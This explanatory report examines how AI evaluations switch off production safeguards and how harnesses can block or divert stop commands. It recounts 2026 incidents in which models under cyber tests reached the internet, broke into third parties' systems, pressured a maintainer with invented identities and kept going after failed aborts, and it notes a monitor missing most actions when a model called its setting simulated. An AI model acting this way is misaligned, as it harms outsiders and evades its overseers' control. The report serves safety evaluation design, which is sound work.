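# Separating test-mode and production safeguards in AI evaluations

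## What test mode, safeguards and safety demands are

AI developers test their models before release, often with some of the released product's protections switched off. In January 2026, one such test at Anthropic became impossible to finish. The model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to end the task, but the stop command did not work. The model kept looking for a way to succeed and entered a stranger's computer, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

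Production is the configuration in which an AI system serves real users or acts on real systems. Test mode is a configuration for evaluation, in which some production safeguards may be off, replaced or simulated. A safeguard is anything that prevents or stops harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or blocking its network connection. Evaluators usually relax safeguards on purpose, to see behaviour that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Anthropic describes this practice as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

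### One task through an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its task during a test, runs the tools, enforces limits, keeps logs and scores the result. One example is *Inspect*, a widely applicable open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Its documentation includes a small capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the model must find a hidden piece of text (the flag) on a practice system.

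The harness first starts a container, an isolated miniature Linux machine, and copies the challenge files into it. It then sends the model a prompt with instructions to explore the system and submit the flag. A language model only produces text, so it explores by writing tool requests, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command inside the container and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then writes its next request. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or the conversation reaches its limit, thirty messages in this example. A scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag, and the model gets up to three attempts. Afterwards, the evaluator can read the whole exchange in a log.

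Everything the model does in such a test passes through the harness, and so does nearly everything it learns about its surroundings. Even if the harness offers a command for quitting the task, it must still read and carry out that command when the model issues it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The distinction also applies to safety actions, since a model's statement that it is stopping does not show that anything stopped.

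"Harness" has other senses. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the test harness of software engineering, a set of scripts and stand-in components that run code under controlled conditions, to the evaluation harness and then the agent harness. An agent harness, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, is the layer that turns a model into a working agent in daily use. According to Macedo, an agent harness controls the work as it happens, while an evaluation harness measures it from outside, afterwards. This distinction is hard to apply to tests of agents. The Inspect exercise supplies the tools, executes the commands and caps the number of messages during the run, then scores at the end, so "evaluation harness" has to cover both control and measurement.

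### Where safeguards sit

Seven layers of safeguards recur in the AI systems discussed here. Some belong to the model itself, some to the harness, and the rest to the provider's servers, the network and the people in charge.

| Layer | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to refuse or break off harmful work | Model |
| Classifiers on input and output | Score the text going into and out of the model, and can block it | Surroundings (provider's servers) |
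| Approval of actions | Allows or denies a tool request before it runs; the approver may be a person, a rule or another model | Harness |
| Monitoring | Watches actions live, or searches the logs later | Surroundings, often using the harness's logs |
| Network limits | Block connections to outside systems | Surroundings |
| Stop command | Ends the run when the model or an operator asks | Harness |
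| Human response | Investigates an alert, halts the work, warns whoever is affected | Surroundings |

The right-hand column is a simplification (a live monitor can run inside the harness, for example), but it shows what happens when a model moves from production into a test. Training carries over because it is part of the model, but safeguards in the harness do not, so a test can lack them without anyone having decided to remove them. For example, Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier judges proposed tool actions before they run. If the classifier denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, a dialog asks the user whether to approve the action. A test that runs the same model through a different harness has no auto mode unless someone rebuilds it there, and it may have no user to answer the dialog.

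The layers also differ in how much understanding they require. A network rule can block the public internet regardless of how the agent plans to solve its task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) makes the general point that checking a narrow safety condition can be easier than solving the problem the agent is working on. This helps less with approval, because an approver may need context to judge what a permitted action will lead to.

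Stop commands are another layer of safeguards, but Lu points out that stopping an agent may leave its work running. The agent may have started a program, scheduled a job for later or handed part of the task to another agent. A program could also begin a new task because it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Someone therefore has to check that the activity has stopped as well as the model.

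Not everyone counts the same layers as safeguards. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines "safeguards" as filters, monitors, blocking systems and other protections around a model or product, which seems to leave out the model's own training. A statement that a model "ran without safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless it names the layers. Readers need at least the details OpenAI asks evaluators to report: the tested system's safeguards, harness, tool access and reasoning setting.

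### Safety demands

The idea of a demand comes from functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection in plants and machines. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003), in a standard for the process industries, describes a demand-mode safety function as one that takes a specified action, such as closing a valve, in response to process conditions or other demands. The function has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces the commission's explanation of a related standard, gives anti-lock brakes as an example. A continuous-mode function, such as the burner control of a furnace, works all the time to keep the equipment in its safe state.

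The two modes fail differently. A burner control that breaks down leads directly to a hazard unless something else intervenes. A failed demand-mode function does no harm until the process also goes wrong, so the fault can go unnoticed. Engineers look for such faults with what the IEC calls a proof test, so that they can restore the system to its designed function. How long a fault might stay hidden depends on how often demands occur. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the standard dividing line of one demand a year, with anything more frequent counted as high demand and the rest as low.

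In AI testing, a safety demand is an event or request that requires a safeguard to act, such as a hazard, an alarm, an operator's stop command or a model's attempt to end a task. The yearly threshold makes little sense for software that runs thousands of tests a day, but its reasoning still applies. An approver that rules on every tool request faces demands constantly, so a fault in it will probably show soon. Few runs may use the stop command, so a broken one can go unnoticed for many runs. Network isolation is closer to continuous mode, since it has to hold for the whole run, whatever the model tries.

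A safety demand is live if real people or systems could be harmed, and simulated if they could not. A request to delete four hundred customer records can be identical whether the customers are real or invented by an evaluator, so a safeguard that receives only the request cannot distinguish the two cases. A demand can be live even during an exercise. The failed stop request of January 2026 came from a model working on a practice target, but an open network connection meant the model could reach other people's machines.

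A harness can suppress or redirect a safeguard's response. The IEC divides a protection system into sensors, a logic solver that determines what to do, and final elements, such as valves, that do it. Software safeguards have a similar chain, and a harness can interrupt it between the decision and the effect. In suppression, something triggers or attempts a safety action and the harness prevents it from taking effect. In redirection, the harness sends the action to a stub (a stand-in routine that returns a fixed reply), an automatic approver or another model instead of its production destination.

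Neither is a defect in itself, but both are dangerous when applied to a live demand. Stand-ins were common in software testing long before language models, and if a harness passed every simulated alarm to the real emergency team, the team would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

### Is it real, is it protected, is it allowed?

Anyone running a test or reading its results needs to know whether the environment is real, whether the safeguard is active and whether the action is authorised. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three. Three invented cases show why each has to be answered separately.

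A travel company tests a booking agent on a copy of its reservation database filled with made-up passengers. The company turns on the production approval step and instructs the agent to use only one test account. The agent tries to cancel every booking in the database. The environment is simulated, the safeguard is active, and the action is unauthorised even though no real passenger could lose a seat.

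Suppose an engineer at a bank turns off the approval step for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. The next morning, a clerk asks the bank's agent to refund a customer. The environment is real and the clerk is authorised to request the refund, but the safeguard is off. Nothing goes wrong with the refund, so nobody learns that the approval step is off.

In another example, a hospital hires a firm to test the security of its public appointment site with an AI model. The contract names one server. The model finds a second server, which belongs to the hospital's pharmacy supplier, and starts guessing passwords. Both servers are real, and the same safeguard, the firm's monitor, covers the model's work on each, but the model has permission to attack only the one named in the contract.

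A test's scope is the set of systems and actions that it authorises. Someone entitled to grant that authorisation has to set the scope, and a model cannot infer it from being able to reach a machine. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

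Configuring the test environment correctly would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without cyber safeguards, both by design. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Test mode and its neighbours

Test mode overlaps in practice with three other arrangements, and reports of incidents often mention them together.

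A sandbox is an isolated space in which a model's code runs, like the container in the Inspect exercise. It limits where the code's effects can go, whereas test mode concerns which safeguards are on. A coding product may run commands in a sandbox for paying customers with all its production safeguards on. An evaluator may also switch safeguards off in a sandbox without noticing that it has a way out. Lu therefore places the sandbox inside a second, outer boundary. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards in the sandbox and let an expected failure continue so they can observe it, but the controls at the outer boundary stay on, and a threat to that boundary ends the run. These outer barriers, called containment, keep a test's effects away from real systems whatever happens inside.

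Engineers rehearse a release in a staging environment, a close copy of the production system. The copy is useful because it resembles production, so it should have the same safeguards that users will get. If approvals are switched off, the staging environment is also in test mode, and a good result there is weak evidence of how the release will behave. Staging systems can also keep live connections, for instance to a payment service or a mail server, so actions taken in them can still cause harm.

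A model without refusal training is a different case because the change is in the model itself, and no harness setting can undo it. Anthropic calls such versions "helpful-only" and sometimes uses them in tests, but it did not use them in the first three incidents it disclosed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) specifies that the models involved lacked the classifiers and monitoring of the released products but had kept their safety training, which did not prevent the break-ins.

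## Why evaluators switch safeguards off, and what the results show

Evaluators justify switching safeguards off with three premises: a capability test is meant to find out what the underlying model can do, production safeguards would hide part of the answer, and containment protects outsiders in the safeguards' place. If all three are true, evaluators may leave the safeguards off for the length of the test. The second premise turned out to hold for only some safeguards. The evidence against the third is stronger, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that models under test had acted against real outsiders.

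### The ability behind the safeguards

Developers measure ability without safeguards because safeguards can fail, and a test with all of them switched on would not show how much harm could follow. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen: users may find a prompt that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak), retrain the model, or obtain a copy from before the developer added protections. Developers also need the measurement early. OpenAI, for example, uses it to work out which safeguards a model needs before release.

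"The underlying model" is hard to test on its own, however, because a model does nothing without a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a coding benchmark of fifty tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Scores also depend on the budget. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators cites AISI hacking tests in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and was still rising at the larger budget. A capability score therefore describes a model with a particular harness and budget, and it is often a lower bound. A tester who disables every classifier but supplies a poor harness will still underestimate the model.

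### Safeguards that block and safeguards that watch

The best evidence that safeguards would hide ability comes from a replay Anthropic ran after its own incidents. It fed the transcripts of the first three incidents to the cyber classifiers of three released models, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. All three classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the system prompt and instructions. Anthropic thinks the instructions were the likely cause, because they described an offensive hacking exercise. It then scored the models' actions alone. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the public internet.

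The figures indicate that in production the classifiers would have stopped the break-ins. In a hacking test, they would also have stopped the legitimate exercise almost as soon as it began. They reacted to hacking itself, as Anthropic built them to do, and did not detect when an exercise became an attack on a third party. With the classifiers on, a skilled model and an incompetent one would both score close to zero, so the premise holds for this kind of safeguard.

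This holds less well for Claude Code's auto mode, which denies single actions and lets the agent carry on. In the replay, auto mode would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block. Anthropic also restarted the models from points where auto mode would have blocked them. In these limited trials, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real target. A test with auto mode on would therefore have measured a mixture of hacking skill and reaction to refusals. Anthropic leaves both the cyber classifiers and auto mode out of its hacking tests because they flag so much.

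Evaluators can measure a model's ability without removing a monitor that searches the logs afterwards, because that monitor blocks nothing. They can also keep a live monitor that steps in only when the model leaves its assigned targets. But these monitors can fail. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model described its surroundings as simulated. It flagged about half when it could not read the reasoning.

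### Removing classifiers or removing refusals

Using a helpful-only model solves a different measurement problem from switching off a classifier. A model that still has its refusal training may decline a task, and a scorer may record a failure that looks like inability. In its playbook, OpenAI lists refusals among the effects that can spoil a capability result and asks evaluators to report how many samples were affected.

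Whether evaluators switch safeguards off also affects what they can conclude from an incident. The break-ins in Anthropic's first three incidents count against the models' safety training, because those models still had it. If helpful-only models had done the same, the break-ins would have been weak evidence about the released versions.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes the models in OpenAI's tests as having "reduced cyber refusals", while OpenAI's technical report describes GPT-5.6 Sol as running "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". Neither phrase makes clear how much of the reduction was in the model and how much was in the software around it. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues similarly criticized Anthropic for reporting results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

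### Whether containment protects outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran without the production classifiers, the production system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request) or the automatic review of risky actions. Isolation from the internet was supposed to contain the test's effects.

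The isolation failed, and agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published a notice of the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to the break-in a day later, and disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

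An earlier sign came on 27 June, when a security tool detected unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has since deployed monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Such monitors would not have compromised the measurement.

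Hacking tests also put unusual strain on containment while the other safeguards are off. OpenAI found that 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved in its internal evaluations were a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox. Anthropic says that hacking tests in general favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

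AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two practice networks. The developers' classifiers were off, and AISI gave the agents internet access with no barrier so that they could download tools and work under the conditions of a capable human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

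These fractions are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI does not think the error explains all of the misbehavior, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

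In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

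The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems but could not protect anyone on the internet, because AISI had left internet access open. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

OpenAI overestimated its barrier, while AISI relied on models not to misuse access it had given them. A barrier can also be missing by mistake, as when the testing firm Irregular left an evaluation connected to the internet (Willison, 2026). These cases weaken the argument for safeguards-off testing, which still justifies removing safeguards that would block the measured behaviour, but only in an environment whose isolation someone has checked. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

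### Which claims each configuration supports

OpenAI's playbook separates claims about capability, claims about the strength of safeguards and comparisons between models. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with safeguards on for all of them or off for all of them. The playbook does not specify how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The table includes these tendencies because readers of incident reports often want to know about them.

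| Claim | Configuration that can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this | Blocking safeguards off, a strong harness, a generous budget | Whether anyone could get the same work out of the released product |
| Strength of safeguards: they hold against attack | Production safeguards on, with skilled attackers trying to get past them | How much harm would follow if they failed |
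| Behaviour in use: the system tends to act this way | Production harness, system prompt and safeguards, with realistic tasks | How the model acts in rare situations or with the safeguards removed |

People usually misread these results by applying a finding made under one set of safeguards to a model running under another. For example, a break-in during a capability test does not show that customers' agents are doing the same. Similarly, a released product may rarely give harmful answers even though the model has the knowledge to give them.

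### The hundredfold difference

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI compared the lightweight, generic system prompts that it uses for research models with the production harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the production setup, the rate of these compromises could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

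OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report gives neither the number of runs nor the underlying rates. The rates matter because they determine how many attacks remain after a hundredfold fall. Over ten thousand runs, a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave about fifty attacks on outside systems, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave about one. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. The report also attributes the production harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex in another. Gertler and colleagues rightly caution that the result is specific to this evaluation and does not establish a general safety multiplier.

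Even with these limits, the figure is a reason to count a system prompt as a safeguard, which few people would do. It also weakens the case for testing in a bare harness. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of their capability tests through Codex, because a stripped-down setup can understate what a model can do. If the same harness and its prompt make out-of-scope attacks much rarer, testers could start from the production setup and remove only what blocks the task. They would still have to check whether the prompt also makes the model too cautious within the exercise.

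### Reading the December 2026 network test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

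Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team watched it or responded. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the virtual setup, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they could skip the outer defences, although they had no login credentials.

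AISI gave the models no internet access this time. It also monitored their actions separately to keep them within the test's limits, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports. The models still showed what they could do, which is good evidence that a capability test can keep such safeguards.

The result supports the claim that, from this starting point, the models can take over a network of this kind without human help. They succeeded in all twelve runs but might not always do so, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards the results as minimum capabilities. That is reasonable in one respect, because a better harness or a bigger budget might well have improved the results.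 It is less clear for the task AISI had in mind, in which the models would have had to break in from outside, because their success rate at that cannot be inferred from these runs. AISI plans to test both an outside and an inside start in the next version.

The comparison with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more reliable if it faced the same network as the newer models. A flaw that every model could exploit would not by itself explain why only the newer ones succeeded.

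Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious about one of the models, concluding that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets differed. But the term matters because one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is to devise and carry out novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In AISI's view, the behaviour in its test supports a Critical rating for both models. The runs fit the high-level goal criterion well but "end-to-end" less well, because the misconfiguration let the models skip a stage of the attack.

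The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't measure how strong those safeguards are. OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests are one measure of that strength. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in those tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also doesn't show how an attack would go against people defending a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautions against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and says they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urges organisations to prepare, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

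### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should publish both kinds of result, and they illustrate why with four models of the time. They first asked chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

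GPT-4o stands out only when the knowledge and compliance results are read together. It looks as worrying as o1 on knowledge, but o1's compliance resembles that of the two models that knew much less. The exercise was a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation, because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and had to use harmless questions in place of a true capability test.

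Publishing both results also helps developers plan. A model may look safe only because it is not yet capable of much, in which case its safeguards have never really been tested. If its successor is more capable, the developer will depend on safeguards of unknown strength.

Testing a model's hacking ability with and without safeguards takes more work than running one test twice. Anthropic's replay suggests that a capture-the-flag exercise would end almost immediately with classifiers on. That would show that the classifiers respond to an openly described attack, but not that they would stop a disguised one. Measuring how well the safeguards hold requires a separate test in which skilled people try to get past them.

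The computing bill is modest compared with the work of building a test. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, whereas AISI spent five months building the network. Running an unprotected model safely also takes time and effort. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations after the 2026 incidents, and resumed them only with new conditions for those organisations.

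Independent testing without safeguards also requires giving more organisations access to models without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommended in 2025 that government AI security institutes receive such access under strict security protocols. AISI, one such institute, had this access in July 2026, when agents in its tests targeted real people. This supports stricter protocols more than it supports refusing access, because without outside testers the public would have to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do.

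Publishing results can also help attackers by showing them which models are worth jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies disclose at least whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, with raw scores as a fuller option. Disclosing only whether a model exceeds the threshold gives attackers less information, but it also gives outsiders less to check. For example, a reader who knew only that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed AISI's test would not know about the misconfigured starting point or the missing security team.

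## How an evaluation harness can block or divert a safety action

A model can only request a stop, so ending a test depends on the harness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a framework for auditing harnesses, write that for agents in general, the harness rather than the model determines which actions are available and when execution ends. A stop request therefore passes through several pieces of ordinary software, some of which exist to keep models working when they lose track of the task.

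### The path of a stop request

Suppose a tester gives a model a hacking exercise and a quit command with a required field for the reason. The practice machine crashes, and the model tries to quit. Inspect's documentation has enough detail to trace the quit request and see where it could fail.

Whether a harness acts on a model's request can depend on the request's form. Inspect's standard agent loop runs until the model calls a special submit command. If the model only writes that it is stopping, the harness replies with a stock message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives the sensible reason that models sometimes announce a command and then fail to issue it. But a model that has decided to stop gets the same message as one that failed to issue a command. Evaluators can replace the message with their own function that ends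 the run, but only if they anticipate the problem.

The harness must then recognise the command. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, used two controllers. The strict controller accepted only correctly formatted commands. The "repair" controller fixed two common formatting mistakes and, if a model asked for the same list of files twice, opened the first relevant file instead. They ran the full experiments with the repair controller because interface failures had dominated several conditions in the strict pilot runs. The study was not about quitting, but a strict controller might reject a misspelt quit command, and a repairing controller might replace it with whatever its designer thought the model meant.

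A recognised command may still need approval. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, once an evaluator switches approval on, Inspect rejects any tool call that no approver covers. An evaluator who writes rules for shell and Python commands but forgets the quit command has disabled it. Inspect also checks a command's arguments before any approver sees it, so a model that left out the reason for quitting would get an error. If an approver rejects a call from a "bridged" agent, an outside product that runs its own tool loop under Inspect's supervision, Inspect discards every other call in the same response. A bridged agent that requested a forbidden action and a stop together would lose both, although Inspect identifies the rejected call so that the model can issue the others again.

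After approval, the command has to reach the run controller, the loop that keeps calling the model. A handler could confirm the request without passing it on. Errors can also get lost at this stage. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists a fix from 28 October 2026 for cases in which a bundle of errors hid a fatal tool error or a limit that should have taken effect. A fix three days later addressed the opposite fault, in which a limit meant for one bridged agent ended the whole attempt at the task.

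Even if the loop ends, programs that the agent started may keep running, as Lu warned. Trying to kill them can also go wrong. Until early October, Inspect could send a kill signal to the wrong program if a job had already finished and an unrelated process had taken over its identification number. Later that month, the developers changed Inspect so that unexpected errors in background helper agents make the attempt fail, which they previously did not.

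For bridged agents, an approval entry in the log means only that Inspect permitted the call. The call may never have run, so someone who finds an approved quit command still has to check how the run ended. Inspect also does not show automatic approvals for these agents.

The chain ends with a human operator, who can attach to a running test, interrupt the agent and send it new instructions, according to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*. If the evaluator has written a custom agent loop without support for this, Inspect ignores the interruption, but the operator can still cancel the current tool call or the whole attempt. An agent can also ask the operator a question if the evaluator has given it a tool for this. If the remote-control server is on, the run then waits until someone connects with software that can display the question. Inspect can send a notification to a phone or a chat channel,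 but evaluators have to enable this for each evaluation.

### Kinds of interference

These failures fall into five groups, which also cover safety actions other than stopping.

| Kind of interference | What happens to the safety action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The harness never offers it | A loop whose only exit is to submit an answer |
| No effect | The harness accepts it, but nothing changes | A quit command that leaves the loop running |
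| Automatic answer | A fixed rule replies in place of a person | An approver that allows every call |
| Sent elsewhere | A stub or another model receives it | An alarm that goes to a stand-in |
| Retried or marked down | The harness repeats the request, or scores stopping as failure | A second attempt after a filter blocks a response |

When a safeguard is absent, nothing attempts the action, so strictly speaking nothing is suppressed. This may also make an absent safeguard the hardest case to notice, because the log of a run without a quit command contains no failed attempts to quit.

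Inspect itself had a fault that made a safety action ineffective. An approver can allow, reject or modify a call. Until version 0.3.278 of 9 October 2026, Inspect offered human approvers the "modify" option, although a person at the terminal has no way to enter a modified call. When a decision to modify arrived without a replacement, Inspect ran the original call, so an operator who chose "modify" because a command looked dangerous would have let it run. Inspect now treats a "modify" decision without a replacement as a rejection.

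Automatic approval is often reasonable. Inspect's automatic approver allows every call by default, and UK AISI recommends it for cases such as reading a file, where asking a person each time would be tedious. In the documentation's example, a human approves shell and Python commands, and a catch-all rule at the end allows everything else. If evaluators forget to list a quit command, the catch-all rightly allows it, but it would also allow a forgotten command that deletes records. Without the catch-all, both would be blocked. Evaluators therefore have to list the commands, because no single default handles both correctly.

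Another model can take the person's place. In the "auto-review" setting of OpenAI's Codex, a reviewer agent handles approval requests that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI says the setting does not expand the main agent's permissions, such as its network access or the folders it can write to. If the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent to find a safer approach or to stop and ask the user. When a customer has chosen auto-review, requests are supposed to go to the reviewer in production. A tester redirects them by using the reviewer in place of a person the real deployment relies on.

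Inspect has an option to retry a request after a content filter blocks the response. The documentation explains that some requests near a filter's decision boundary succeed on another attempt. Suppose a filter blocks a borderline request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. With three retries, the request succeeds in about 59% of cases instead of 20%, because the filter blocks all four attempts only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Retrying suits a test of what the model can do, but it would make the results of a filter test misleading unless attackers could retry in the same way.

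A harness can also let the model stop and then score the run as an ordinary failure. David and Gervais avoided this by giving every failed run a label that distinguishes refusals from tool failures and other causes. The labels were useful for comparing two versions of Gemma 4 31B. The official version succeeded on 0.7% of their security tasks, while a version with its refusals reduced succeeded on 14.0%. The traces contained no refusals that could explain the gap, which also appeared on ordinary coding tasks.

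Scores matter more if developers train on them, because a model may then learn that stopping never earns a reward. Anthropic now includes some deliberately impossible tasks in training and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone.

### The abort command that did not work

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise when it accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine. This made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. According to Anthropic, the model recognised this and issued a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. The environment, which an outside partner had built, also had an open internet connection, which was a separate mistake.

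The model first tried other permitted ways to reach its target. When these failed, it explored its surroundings, found a route to the internet and came across a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget, which was the only limit that still worked.

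The transcript recorded all these attempts to leave, but Anthropic did not find the incident until a search that began in August, when it was assembling records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. An automatic alert after a second failed abort would have shown that something was wrong, even if the harness had no way to recognise hacking.

If the first abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine. It is much less clear whether being unable to leave made the model more willing to attack. The broken abort command did not force it to break into computers, since it could have spent its remaining budget on harmless attempts or submitted a wrong answer. Anthropic investigated such questions for its other three incidents by restarting the models from points in edited transcripts. It has not done this for the Opus 4.6 run, which it found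 later and which involved an early version of an older model.

### Offering a model a way out

Anthropic tested an exit on an unreleased research model from one of the other incidents. In the original run, the model's practice target shut down during the exercise because the environment limited it to 24 hours. The model searched for the target, reached the public internet, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica and broke into a stranger's system.

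The researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that allowed the model to end the task with a specific command if it believed a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification and would face no penalty. When the replay began where the model discovered that its target was down, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the replay began where the model was questioning whether its surroundings were real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40% of cases.

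In another replay, the researchers gave the model no exit and only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It never attacked the real targets, but instead of giving up it always began looking for simulated ones that might count. Anthropic suggests that a drive to finish, combined with no way to abort, would make the model prone to mistaking a real target for a simulated one.

The experiment is good evidence that an approved exit changes this model's behaviour, especially just after it has lost its target, but it does not show which part of the offer made the difference. The new instructions combined a command, a legitimate reason to use it and a promise of no penalty. They also included a hint that the environment might have failed, which was the possibility the model needed to consider. A replay that offered the command without the promise or the hint would help separate these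 effects.

The lower figure also has several possible explanations. Doubt about whether the internet is real may not seem to meet the condition for leaving, while a dead target is clearly a failure in the environment. The model may also have become less likely to abandon its search by then. Whatever the reason, 60% of the replays from that point continued for at least ten turns with an exit available, so an exit cannot replace a barrier between the test and the internet.

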